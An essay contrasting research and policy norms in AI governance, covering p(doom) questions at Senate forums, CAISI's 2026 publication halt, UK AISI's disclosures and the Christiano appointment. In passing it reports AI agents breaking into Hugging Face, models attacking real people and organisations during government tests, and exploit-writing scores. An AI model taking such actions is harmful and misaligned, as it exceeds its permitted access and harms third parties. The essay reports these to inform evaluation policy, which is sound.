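# Conflicting professional norms in AI research and AI policy work

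## Which norms do research and policy work follow, and why?

Artificial intelligence (AI) research and AI policy work are separate professions with different ideas of good conduct. Researchers learn to publish what they find, say how sure they are, often as a number, and criticise each other openly. People in policy work (civil servants, legislative aides, lobbyists, think-tank staff) learn to keep confidences, repeat agreed points, look even-handed and hold together alliances whose members disagree on many issues. Governments want people who can explain and test advanced AI systems, and many of those people trained as researchers. When they move into policy work, they can lose respect for habits that were admired in research.

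On 6 December 2023 Chuck Schumer, then majority leader of the US Senate, held a closed meeting on AI "doomsday scenarios". According to Axios' *Senate AI forums wrap for 2023 this week* (2023), the expected guests included Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, and Aleksander Madry, head of preparedness at its competitor OpenAI. Schumer began by asking everyone present for their p(doom), the informal name for a person's credence that AI will cause a catastrophe. A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability between 0 and 100 per cent. Speakers differ on which catastrophe they mean, and by when. Some mean extinction risk, the chance that AI leads to the death of all humans, while others include lesser disasters.

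The question is ordinary among AI safety researchers. Someone who offers 15 per cent at a seminar expects colleagues to ask what the figure is based on, and may leave with a different one. Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023) reported that answers in the Senate room varied widely and that some people declined to give one. A participant called the moment "kind of surreal". Schumer later confirmed that the topic had come up but would not give his own number. In his prepared remarks that morning, *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (2023), he had promised a discussion in "concrete and sober terms" and said the goal was not to cause panic.

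The guests who declined to give a number may not have had one, or may have considered who else would hear it. People who repeat a figure from a seminar usually include some of the reasoning behind it, but that may not happen with a figure from a meeting with senators. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a p(doom) of 10 per cent can be shorthand inside a lab for enormous uncertainty about a new technology, whereas people outside hear a safety alarm, since almost nobody would board a plane on those odds.

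### Publication and confidentiality

The sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic account of why scientists publish in *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942), which named four norms. Universalism means judging a claim by impersonal criteria, whoever makes it. "Communism", which later writers mostly call communalism, means that findings belong to everyone. Disinterestedness means working for the common enterprise rather than private gain, and organised scepticism means scrutinising claims before accepting them. Merton derived all four from what he took to be the purpose of science, extending certified knowledge. He called secrecy the antithesis of communism because nobody else can check or build on a result that its finder keeps secret.

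Scientists also need a reason to share their findings. In Merton's account, they give up nearly all property rights in a discovery in return for recognition, which depends on publication. That is why they fight so bitterly over who made a discovery first, as Newton and Leibniz did over calculus. It also explains the mixed feelings about Henry Cavendish, who kept important discoveries to himself. Merton quotes Aldous Huxley's view that such a man seems "selfish and anti-social", although Cavendish's silence harmed no one and gained him nothing.

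A civil servant who published this way would be breaking the rules of the job. *The Civil Service code* forbids UK officials to disclose official information without authority, even after they leave, and requires ministerial authorisation for any contact with the media. Officials must also handle information as openly as possible within the law and never mislead ministers or Parliament, though they may very often have to keep quiet.

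Confidentiality helps people who must make and defend decisions get honest advice. An official should be able to tell a minister in writing that a favoured scheme will fail, and then carry it out if the minister goes ahead. The Code requires both: officials must not ignore inconvenient facts when they advise, and must not frustrate a policy once ministers have decided on it. If the advice leaked, the opposition would use it against the minister, who would stop asking for such advice. The Code does not state this reasoning, but it requires officials to keep the confidence of present ministers while remaining able to win that of a future government. Politicians make a similar case for private meetings. In Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer delivers remarks*, Schumer said after the first of his AI forums that the participants had talked to each other "unvarnished". This is weak evidence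 because he was praising his own event, but it shows what he thought privacy was for.

Legislative aides go further and try to keep even their names out of view. The Benton Institute's *Whisper-Quiet Hill Aides Must Speak Up Without Standing Out* attributes to Washington staffers the ethos "Do the homework, don't seek the glory", along with a warning never to upstage the boss. Members of Congress answer to the voters, and when an aide takes a public position, it is less clear whether that position is the aide's or the member's. Aides therefore tend to speak "on background", which means a reporter may use the information but not name the speaker. In the Education Writers Association's *Who decides what's off the record*, a journalist recalls two congressional staffers, one from each party, who told an audience of several hundred that their remarks on higher education, an uncontroversial subject,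 would be on background or off the record. The journalist refused and quoted them both.

In AI, both rules apply inside certain offices. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025) is a government research body that tests advanced AI models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025) does such testing within the Commerce Department. According to *The US AI policy landscape*, a careers guide, CAISI also leads evaluations of what US adversaries' AI systems can do. Scientists at both bodies produce findings that other scientists would like to read but that a government may prefer to withhold. CAISI's reports stopped in 2026.

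### Stated odds and agreed messages

AI safety researchers have a further habit that Merton did not describe. Many of them attach probabilities to their predictions and keep score. A common measure is the Brier score: take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and square the result. Lower is better. A forecaster who said 90 per cent scores 0.01 if the event comes about and 0.81 if it does not, while one who said 50 per cent scores 0.25 either way. Now suppose a forecaster's real credence is q but the number they announce is p. The score they should expect is

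q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

and this is smallest when p equals q. Shading a forecast upwards to sound urgent, or downwards to sound respectable, makes the expected score worse. People who have spent years under that rule come to regard a shaded number as a kind of cheating, and a refusal to give one as evasion.

The practice also solves a problem with words. A prediction that something "could happen any year now" is almost impossible to get wrong. Daniel Kokotajlo, who once forecast AI progress for OpenAI, used nearly those words to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, about the automation of AI research. He then added a guess of about 50 per cent by the end of 2028, as Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, records. The second statement has a date in it, and anyone can enter it in a tally of his forecasts when the date arrives. (A credence in human extinction is harder to score,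 for the obvious reason.)

Policy work has no scorekeeper of this kind, and the job often involves shading what one says. In message discipline, for example, everyone in an organisation or coalition repeats a few agreed points and leaves other beliefs unsaid. The Los Angeles Times' *Essential Politics* (2022) describes a call on which White House officials, speaking anonymously, told reporters that they would be "relentlessly focused" on what the president had done for people's lives. When reporters asked about the political impact of the previous week's search of Donald Trump's property, the officials repeated the point. A memo with much the same content and its authors' names on it had gone out minutes earlier.

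There is a reason for this, although it looks absurd to academics and the newspaper noted the irony too. The audience for a political message hears only a small fraction of it, secondhand, and reporters choose which fraction. An official who adds six interesting qualifications gives reporters six chances to quote something other than the main message. White House staff also have to advance the administration's policies whatever their personal positions, according to *The US AI policy landscape*, so an aide's own probability estimates are irrelevant.

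A related habit is apparent neutrality, which means being seen by all political sides as having no stake or agenda, whatever one privately believes. In Britain this is close to a legal duty for officials. The *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010* requires the Civil Service Code to make them serve the government of the day "whatever its political complexion", with objectivity and impartiality. Under the Code, they must do so whatever their own political beliefs, and must not let those beliefs determine their advice. This allows a new government to keep the old government's staff. Otherwise it would have to either replace the people who know how things work or take advice from suspected opponents.

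Legislators prize neutrality because they cannot check most of what experts tell them. In a 2016 survey that the Brennan Center cites, 81 per cent of senior congressional staffers called access to high-quality, nonpartisan expertise very important, but only 24 per cent were very satisfied with what they had. Lobbyists fill the gap. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* reports that Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in one year, Google $16.5 million, and Anthropic and OpenAI $6 million between them. It argues that Congress needs people who can tell when an apparently neutral claim has a political stance behind it. A staffer with little time and no way to test a claim has to ask who is making it and what they want. This is nearly the reverse of Merton's universalism, since a scientist who can rerun an experiment does not need to know who did it.

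A stated p(doom) can damage a speaker because it is off the agreed message and suggests an agenda. It may also fall outside the Overton window, the range of positions that people can voice in politics at a given time without losing standing. Policymakers can still have a use for degrees of risk. The Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence* reported that after the 2023 forum Senator Todd Young complained about sorting risks into "doomsday level" and "not doomsday level", and asked for a vocabulary and a method for measuring the gradations in between. Some technical people also don't give a number. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who took part in the forum, wrote afterwards in *AI Doomsday Scenarios and How to Guard Against Them* that the chance of a misaligned AI accidentally wiping people out seemed "vanishingly small".

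New York City Council heard both ways of speaking on 5 October 2026. Alex Turner, formerly a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three". *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that policy staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta could not put a number on the worst case. *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026), an Associated Press report, says they told the council that their systems were already improving daily life and stressed their focus on safety. They may have withheld a number to stay on message, or they may honestly not have had one, since many careful people think no defensible number exists. Listeners in the chamber had no way to tell which.

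### Criticism and coalitions

Organised scepticism is how a research field finds its mistakes. Researchers are bad at spotting their own errors and have little wish to, while their rivals have both the skill and the motive. When the criticism is public, third parties with no stake in the dispute can also read the objection and the reply and decide between them. People do take offence, even though the criticism is meant to be aimed at the claim and not the person. A field can survive a lot of that because research doesn't depend on winning critics' votes.

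A bill usually needs votes from people who support it for different reasons. Most legislation in the US Senate needs 60 of the 100 senators to get past a filibuster, and on few subjects do 60 senators agree on the reasons. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, although the moratorium had come close to passing. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican whose main technology cause was children's online safety, had been close to accepting a five-year version from its sponsor, Ted Cruz. Opponents sent her a letter with more than a hundred signatures from children's safety groups, along with a legal analysis which concluded that the compromise would not protect children as she believed. She withdrew her support. Campaigners who feared AI catastrophe wanted the same vote from her, and she did not have to share their fears to cast it. Publicly arguing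 that week that online safety was a distraction from extinction would have been legitimate criticism, but it would have been rather foolish while they wanted her as an ally.

Research and policy work also treat credit differently. In Merton's account, scientists depend on recognition for being first. Senator Mike Rounds, who helped to run the 2023 forums, told reporters that committees would be less willing to take up the organisers' ideas if the organisers claimed "pride of ownership" over them. He said it was better to hand the ideas over, let the committees work on them, and grin about it afterwards. A researcher would call that giving away authorship, but Rounds accepted it so that colleagues would treat a bill as their own.

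### Exceptions on both sides

People do not always follow these norms. *Investigating the links between questionable research practices, scientific norms and organisational culture*, which draws on a survey of researchers, found that only a small majority were committed to communalism, organised scepticism and universalism. Support for disinterestedness was weaker, and a small majority thought researchers should change their interests to get funding. Merton gave the example of 1914, when ninety-three German scientists and scholars, including Max Planck and Fritz Haber, signed a wartime manifesto, and scientists began to accuse colleagues in enemy countries of bias and incompetence. Merton observed that this conduct was a disgrace by the standard of universalism but would count as patriotism in another setting. According to *Merton's `Norms' in Political and Intellectual Context* (2007), he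 was following the German sociologist Max Weber, who held that science and politics each have a different ethos.

Much AI research now takes place in companies, where secrecy is normal because publishing a training method helps competitors and publishing a weakness may help attackers. Kokotajlo told the senators that he had resigned from OpenAI partly so that he could speak more freely about the industry. He also said that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the nonprofit AI evaluator METR got six days on the premises and permission to examine only one of several incidents. A researcher who moves from such a company to a government institute may be moving towards openness.

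Policy work can also be public and blunt. Legislators hold public hearings partly to attract attention. The New York hearing brought in all 51 council members and two witnesses under subpoena, which Gioino (2026) calls a rarity for the council in *It's ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control*. Some campaigners brief lawmakers as bluntly as they would address a conference. Malo Bourgon, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, attended the 2023 forum where others declined to answer Schumer. He argued in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (Bourgon, 2023) that people should expect to lose control of the future to very capable AI.

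Whether policy staff are expected to be politically neutral depends on their post. Britain's Civil Service Code exempts special advisers, the political aides ministers bring in with them, from its requirements of objectivity and impartiality. In the US executive branch, most staff are nonpartisan civil servants who stay on when a new president takes office, while the political appointees above them leave. Congressional aides almost always pick a party and stay with it, and one who tried to seem equally useful to both would have trouble getting hired by either.

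## What can a researcher publish after joining government?

Researchers who join a government AI institute can usually keep publishing their methods and some of their results, but other people decide what is published and when. Intelligence officials, company lawyers and political appointees can each stop a paper. In June 2026 the White House reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the models it tested. Some reports on Chinese models have appeared since. UK AISI continued to publish during this time, though much of its work also remains unpublished.

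### Between a finding and a publication

Suppose a CAISI researcher tests an American company's unreleased model and finds that it can write working attacks on a popular web browser. At a university, the researcher would warn the browser's makers, wait for them to fix the flaws, and then post a paper. In government, the researcher would face at least four obstacles to publishing the same finding, in varying order.

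Classification limits what an official can publish. Under rules that President Obama issued in 2009, US officials may classify information only if they can identify damage to national security that its release could cause, and may not do so to avoid embarrassment. An official who publishes classified material without authority risks prison. Whether a finding is classified can depend on which programme produced it. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists leading "unclassified evaluations" of dangerous capabilities among CAISI's duties. (NIST is the standards agency that houses CAISI. The longer name dates from autumn 2026, after President Trump ordered the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* reported.)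 If an intelligence agency ran the same browser test inside a classified programme, the result would be secret from the start.

Government researchers may also need to have their work reviewed before publication. Reviewers at NIST read staff manuscripts for technical quality, much as a journal's referees would. Security review is stricter. People who get access to the most sensitive intelligence generally promise to submit their later writing to the government, and the promise still binds them after they leave. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a memoir about the fall of Saigon without submitting it. In 1980 the Supreme Court made him give up his earnings from the book, even though the government conceded for the purposes of the case that it contained no classified information.

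Companies also set terms on what government researchers can publish. CAISI relies on voluntary agreements with developers for access to unreleased models, and sometimes to versions the public never gets. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI tested Anthropic and OpenAI models with the "system-level safeguards" (filters around a model that block dangerous requests) switched off. A company that dislikes how CAISI handles its information can decline to offer such a version next time. It is also a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's trade secrets without authority, even if the information isn't classified. AI companies closely guard information among their own staff too. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026 over its rules for handling information, on grounds they dispute.

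A researcher in government needs the consent of the people in charge to publish even a finding that is unclassified, well reviewed and free of trade secrets. In Britain that consent may have to come from a minister, and in the United States from the White House.

The law treats these obstacles differently. Classified information and trade secrets are legally secret, and a researcher's manager usually has no power to waive that. Much of the rest is withheld at officials' discretion. They could release it, a court may order them to do so under the Freedom of Information Act, and an employee who leaks it is more likely to be fired than prosecuted. Britain makes a similar distinction. The Official Secrets Act 1989 makes it an offence for officials to make damaging disclosures about subjects such as defence and intelligence, while other breaches of the Civil Service Code's ban on unauthorised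 disclosure are normally disciplinary matters. Outsiders often can't tell whether research is legally secret or merely withheld, because it goes unpublished in both cases.

### The halt at CAISI

Before June 2026 CAISI published evaluations of named models, most of them Chinese. In September 2025 it reported that models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. In NIST's announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick summed this up as "American AI dominates". NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, followed in November 2025, and a report on DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026. CAISI had also tested American models. In late 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute, it and its British counterpart published joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.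 The 2025 and 2026 reports suited the administration, so they are poor evidence of how free CAISI was to publish unwelcome findings.

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". It directed the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" for testing the cyber capabilities of advanced models. The NSA director would decide when to share the assessments with AI developers and researchers, so a scientist who works on the benchmarks needs the director's approval even to show the results to other scientists.

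The order also called for a voluntary framework under which companies could give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft had reportedly set the period at 90 days.

On 9 June, a week after the signing, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government put the order into effect, though CAISI would keep testing models for other parts of the government. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's report. The Journal's unnamed sources said Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was one of the officials behind the instruction. They linked it to growing concern that people could use advanced models, such as Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Anthropic had at first given Mythos only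 to selected organisations so that they could look for security flaws. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the instruction to the Journal and called the president's AI agenda a "whole-of-government effort".

If the report is right, the White House withheld CAISI's findings without making them legally secret. The classified benchmarking covers cyber capability. CAISI also tests biological and chemical risks, and its mandate requires its own evaluations to be unclassified. The instruction was supposed to be temporary.

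Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a letter dated 26 June and addressed to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. Budd (2026) argued that open findings help later researchers and that CAISI had publicly shown how Chinese models compared with American ones, including their security flaws. He agreed that the NSA's expertise was critical and that adversaries might steal American technology. His request for CAISI was modest: "to the extent possible, allow its research to be published". His office's heading for the letter four days later, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), was a little firmer, since "resume" implies that publication had stopped. Budd wrote mostly about the benefits of open research to American AI developers and researchers, and tied them to the country's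 lead in AI. That was probably a better way to persuade this White House than the principle a researcher might have begun with, that others must be able to check a result.

A White House official told Semafor that the government had finished its AI model evaluation framework by the 1 August deadline, and on 4 August officials went through it with companies. Forlini (2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among them in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, but was less sure that the text was final. Three sources told Axios that the administration would show the framework only to participating companies (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules". In early November, The Information reported that the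 administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

Calling the framework "secret" may be legally inaccurate. Axios noted that the order makes the benchmarking classified but doesn't require the framework to be published. Companies that have seen the framework may have agreed to keep it confidential, since Axios expected it to include confidentiality and nondisclosure rules. The administration has given no reason for not publishing it. Forlini could not establish whether the motive was national security, a wish to avoid comments from outside experts or something else.

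### Whether publication has resumed

It has, in part. NIST (2026) released CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July, 38 days after the Journal's story. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run it. Six days later, NIST released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report on a newer Moonshot model. An assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 followed.

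Work on methods has also continued. In October, NIST and CISA, working with the NSA, issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while companies train and test AI agents (gHale, *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, 2026). On 24 November, NIST released a draft on evaluating uplift, the extra ability a person gains from using an AI system, for instance to plan an attack. The draft, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is open for public comment until 22 February 2027.

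So the Associated Press exaggerated when it reported on 8 November, in a story carried as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". But as of early December, NIST's list of the centre's updates included no assessment devoted to an American model since June. The list is incomplete (it omits the Kimi K2 Thinking evaluation), so such an assessment may exist. The list also shows none from the year before the halt. An outsider therefore can't tell whether the White House stopped a finished report on an American model in June or CAISI had none to publish.

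CAISI has a practical reason to write about Chinese models, which is that it can test them without the developer's help. It downloaded Z.ai's GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on its own cloud servers. It also has a political reason, because reports on the weaknesses of Chinese AI help American companies sell theirs. Both reasons applied before the halt, and either alone would produce the same list.

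The people who would have to argue for wider publication are in a weak position. CAISI has had no permanent head since Collin Burns was removed in April and his successor resigned a few months later. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials will alter or tone down findings to please the industry, while others hope the arrangement will bring the centre more influence and money. ABC News reports that CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets.

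### What UK AISI publishes and holds back

UK AISI publishes on American models as well as Chinese ones, and it released results on Mythos, the model that reportedly worried the White House. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) covered technical guidance the institute published in October 2026 on gaps in how developers train and evaluate advanced models. In August, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI models had attacked "real people and organizations" during the institute's tests. The news reflected badly on two companies whose cooperation the institute needs, and arguably on the institute itself.

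The UK AI Safety Institute has also published results with some details withheld. In May 2024 it released test scores for five models from major companies but identified them only by colours, such as Red and Purple. Readers could learn roughly what leading models could do that spring, but not which company to question about it. A journal referee would object that other researchers can't repeat the tests without knowing which models were used. The scores may still be enough for an official deciding whether the technology in general needs attention.

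Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind to become a research director at AISI, where he started in April 2024 and later became chief scientist. He had expected to give up technical safety research and advise policymakers instead, because he thought the important research needed access that only AI companies have. In *Reflections on AISI* (Irving, 2026), where he announced that he was leaving the institute, he called this "a bad take". He had found far more room for independent research than he expected, and had come to think that safety teams inside companies pursue a fairly narrow set of strategies, partly because of groupthink.

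His influence was only sometimes public. In his first few days he advised on the wording of the Seoul Commitments, the safety pledges that AI companies made at a summit in May 2024, to get the technical details right. The Mythos results were also visible, and attracted wide attention in the British and other governments. Much else happened behind the scenes, and he wrote only "I assure you it is happening" about that work. This is a strange sentence for a scientist to write, because readers can't check it, but a civil servant would find it normal and might think it already disclosed a lot.

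Irving also wrote that friction with the rest of government had in many ways eased over time. He thought this was because officials tend to allow a team more freedom when it uses the freedom it has to do things differently and gets results. He was hardly neutral, since he was staying on as an adviser and the same post invited experienced researchers to apply for his job. The post gives no example of a rule that officials relaxed or a paper they blocked.

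CAISI's experience suggests that results aren't always enough. By June 2026 it had produced work that a Republican senator praised, and OpenAI had just called for the government to strengthen it, but the White House restricted it anyway. Irving's mechanism probably needs senior officials who want the results and stay in post long enough to remember who delivered them.

Irving's account also helps explain why some of the institute's work is easier to publish. For some risks, such as people misusing AI to make biological weapons, companies already have safeguards, and the institute's staff try to break them. If they succeed, the details are useful to real attackers until the company fixes the flaw. When the institute began researching how to keep control of a disobedient AI system, no company had defences of that kind, so researchers simulated some and attacked those. Irving does not discuss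 what this means for publication, but a paper about breaking a simulated defence should be fairly safe to release. It will get less safe as companies install real ones, which he says OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to do.

### Security against outside checking

People who want to withhold results argue that a good test of a dangerous capability can also help an attacker, who may learn which model to use and how to get around its safeguards. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that involved building software attacks, and the model never refused. CAISI's report included this finding, even though anyone can download the model and the finding could lead some readers to choose it for attacks. The report described a private set of 30 malicious cyber requests only in general terms, and gave scores for the model's answers but not the answers themselves. The security argument for withholding is much stronger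 for the requests and answers than for the scores.

It is also hard to square with what the government allowed CAISI to print. On ExploitBench, a test of how far a model can turn known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks, CAISI gave these scores:

| Model | Developer | ExploitBench score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 57.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 40.7 |
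| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 38.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 21.4 |

The first three are American models tested with their outer filters off. So about five weeks after officials reportedly stopped the reports over fears about models like Mythos, the government published a measure of how good Mythos was at building attacks. The measure appeared in a report about a Chinese model, which included the American figures for comparison. Perhaps officials had decided by then that scores alone were harmless. If so, their worry about attackers does not explain why a similar report on an American model should remain unpublished.

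Another argument for withholding findings is that companies provide their models voluntarily and may stop if the tester embarrasses them. This is plausible, and the versions with the filters off would be the easiest to refuse. But the record so far gives the argument only modest support. UK AISI was still testing Anthropic and OpenAI models in 2026, after two years of publishing. OpenAI's support for CAISI is weaker evidence that publishing doesn't threaten access, because CAISI's reports had mostly embarrassed OpenAI's Chinese competitors. Companies may also continue to cooperate with UK AISI partly because it leaves out names and sensitive details, so it would be rash to conclude that full disclosure would not reduce access.

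The first argument for publishing is that AI companies' claims need outside checking. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI systems still depend entirely on tests run by the companies or by vendors they choose. Government testers can check such claims independently. Z.ai had advertised GLM-5.2's coding ability as roughly between that of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI found it 12 percentage points behind Opus 4.8 on a public coding benchmark. On a private benchmark, which developers could not have trained their models on, GLM-5.2 was 19 points behind Opus 4.8 and scored well below even the older Opus 4.6. Buyers relying only on Z.ai's claim would have overrated the model.

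Outsiders can check some of CAISI's work. The report includes margins of error, the settings its staff used, and a warning that its scores on one public benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators' scores. Another laboratory could download GLM-5.2 and repeat the public tests, but it could not repeat the private ones or obtain the American models without their filters. There are scientific as well as security reasons to keep test questions private, since a model that has seen them in training will look better than it is. Under Merton's norm of communalism, CAISI would publish the questions, but the test would then stop working.

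Publication also gives people in different offices and countries a shared baseline, which a classified benchmark can provide only to people with clearances. CAISI rates models on a common scale, where a lead of d points multiplies the odds of solving a task by 10^(d/400). If one model has an even chance at a task, a model 400 points above it has odds of 10 to 1, or about 91 per cent. By this measure GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched an OpenAI model from the previous December. Officials who argue about export controls can at least start from the same six-month gap. The joint report on Kimi K3 gives two governments a shared baseline. It put the model ahead of GLM-5.2, which NIST says was the most cyber-capable open-weight model in June.

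Neither argument for withholding fits the unreleased framework very well. It consists of rules for access and confidentiality, and is unlikely to help anyone attack a browser. Officials might reasonably hide an exact threshold so that developers can't tune a model to fall just below it, but they could redact the threshold and publish the rest. The companies that took part already know the terms, but Semafor pointed out that those that were not briefed could face a complicated choice about whether to opt in.

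## Can a researcher with known views be seen as neutral?

A government can control what researchers publish after they join, but not what they published before. Someone who has spent years posting forecasts, giving interviews and signing open letters arrives with a searchable record. Other researchers value this record because it helps them judge how the person reasons. But if the person's new role depends on appearing neutral, opponents can use the record to argue that the person made up their mind before looking at the evidence.

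Apparent neutrality is a poor guide to who is unbiased, because career officials have opinions too but few have published any. If two candidates think an AI catastrophe is equally likely, only the one who said so publicly will have to explain that view to a hostile committee.

It still makes sense for an official to care about a tester's views. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a new model is dangerous, and asks a tester. The official believes that this tester reports danger in 90 per cent of cases where it exists and in 10 per cent of cases where it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, a warning should raise the official's credence to

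(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 69 per cent.

If the official instead believes that the tester leans towards alarm, and would report danger in 99 per cent of dangerous cases and 50 per cent of harmless ones, the same warning raises the official's credence to only 33 per cent. This suspicion weakens the warning even if the tester has no such lean. A clean report, by contrast, is more reassuring from the supposed alarmist, lowering the official's credence to about 0.5 per cent, compared with about 2.7 per cent for a tester without a lean.

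### Pielke's four roles

The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. described four roles for scientists in *The Honest Broker* (2007). If an AI model could write software attacks, a pure scientist would publish a paper on how it did so and leave others to decide whether the paper mattered. A science arbiter would answer decision-makers' factual questions, such as whether the model was better at this than last year's, without offering an opinion on policy. An issue advocate would try to narrow the choice by arguing for a particular policy, such as a licence requirement. An honest broker would set out the available policies and their likely consequences, including policies the decision-makers had not considered, and leave the choice to them.

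Pielke considers all four roles legitimate. He objects to "stealth issue advocacy", in which scientists say they are only reporting the science while they promote a policy. Critics of AI researchers in government often make this accusation, even if they don't use his term.

Someone who tests models for a government institute needs to be a science arbiter. The head of the institute also needs to be an honest broker whenever a minister or cabinet secretary asks what to do about the results. Pielke thought committees with a range of views usually do this better than one person can. A Senate aide works for an elected advocate and owes the senator loyalty more than neutrality. Some people take on two roles at once. Yoshua Bengio chairs an international scientific report that recommends no policies, and he also campaigns for policies in his own name.

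Arbiters can only settle questions that evidence can settle. Pielke contrasts people in a building who learn that a tornado is coming, and who all want to survive, with people who disagree about abortion. Better information helps the first group decide what to do, but does little for people whose values conflict. Whether a model can help a novice grow a pathogen is mostly a question for an arbiter, but the chance that AI will ruin humanity's future is not, because no test can measure it today. A tester who has publicly estimated that chance has therefore spoken outside the arbiter's role, though that doesn't make the tests any worse. A better objection to the tester's neutrality is that a person worried about catastrophe may choose to test for bioweapons risks rather than bias in hiring software.

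### Paul Christiano and the 50 per cent figure

Paul Christiano formerly ran OpenAI's language model alignment team. He pioneered reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training models on people's judgements of their answers, and later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. In March 2024 VentureBeat reported that staff and scientists at NIST had threatened to resign over his expected appointment to the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called. They reportedly feared that his ties to effective altruism and longtermism would compromise the institute's objectivity. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to work out how to help others most, and longtermism is an offshoot that prioritises humanity's long-term future.

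The report of a revolt relies on "at least two" anonymous sources with direct knowledge of the situation. VentureBeat does not say whether they worked at NIST or how many people had threatened to leave, so the revolt could have been large or limited to a couple of angry colleagues. One source also said the hire had been rushed through in secret, a complaint staff could make about any candidate. VentureBeat asked the institute's director, the Commerce Secretary and Christiano for comment but had received no replies when it published.

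It did quote Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, who called Christiano "extremely qualified" for the institute's work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. But Kaushik also said he understood why NIST's scientists were apprehensive, since they were used to "highly grounded" measurement and now had to evaluate hypothetical risks. He hoped the secretary would reconsider the appointment if it drove out the best of them.

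None of the objections that VentureBeat attributed to staff concerned Christiano's p(doom), but other outlets raised it. A week later, The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* described him as predicting a "50/50" chance of AI wiping out humanity. After the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* named him head of AI safety in April, SiliconANGLE (2024) introduced him as the team member "who has been referred to as a former AI doomer". An Ars Technica article, excerpted in Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute*, said some people feared his appointment would encourage "non-scientific thinking".

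The figure came from an April 2023 interview on the Bankless podcast. According to Fortune (2023), Christiano said that shortly after AI systems reach human level, "maybe you're getting more up to a 50-50 chance of doom". The estimate was tentative and conditional on AI reaching that level, and he did not equate "doom" with everyone dying.

Christiano explained the difference soon afterwards in a written post, because people had misread his numbers. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, lists the post and notes his estimate of a 22 per cent chance of an AI takeover. He put the chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI at 20 per cent, and the chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future in the same period at 46 per cent. The last figure is close to the one from the podcast, and it includes futures in which most people survive and disasters that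 AI does not cause directly. The Daily Beast more than doubled his estimate by applying the podcast figure to a different event. Christiano also warned readers to treat his numbers as having "0.5 significant figures", and said he might give 33 per cent one day and 66 per cent another.

These explanations had been public for almost a year before the appointment but helped him little, though he still got the job. His choice of words was part of the problem, since a casual listener could easily take "doom" to mean extinction.

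### Collin Burns and Anthropic

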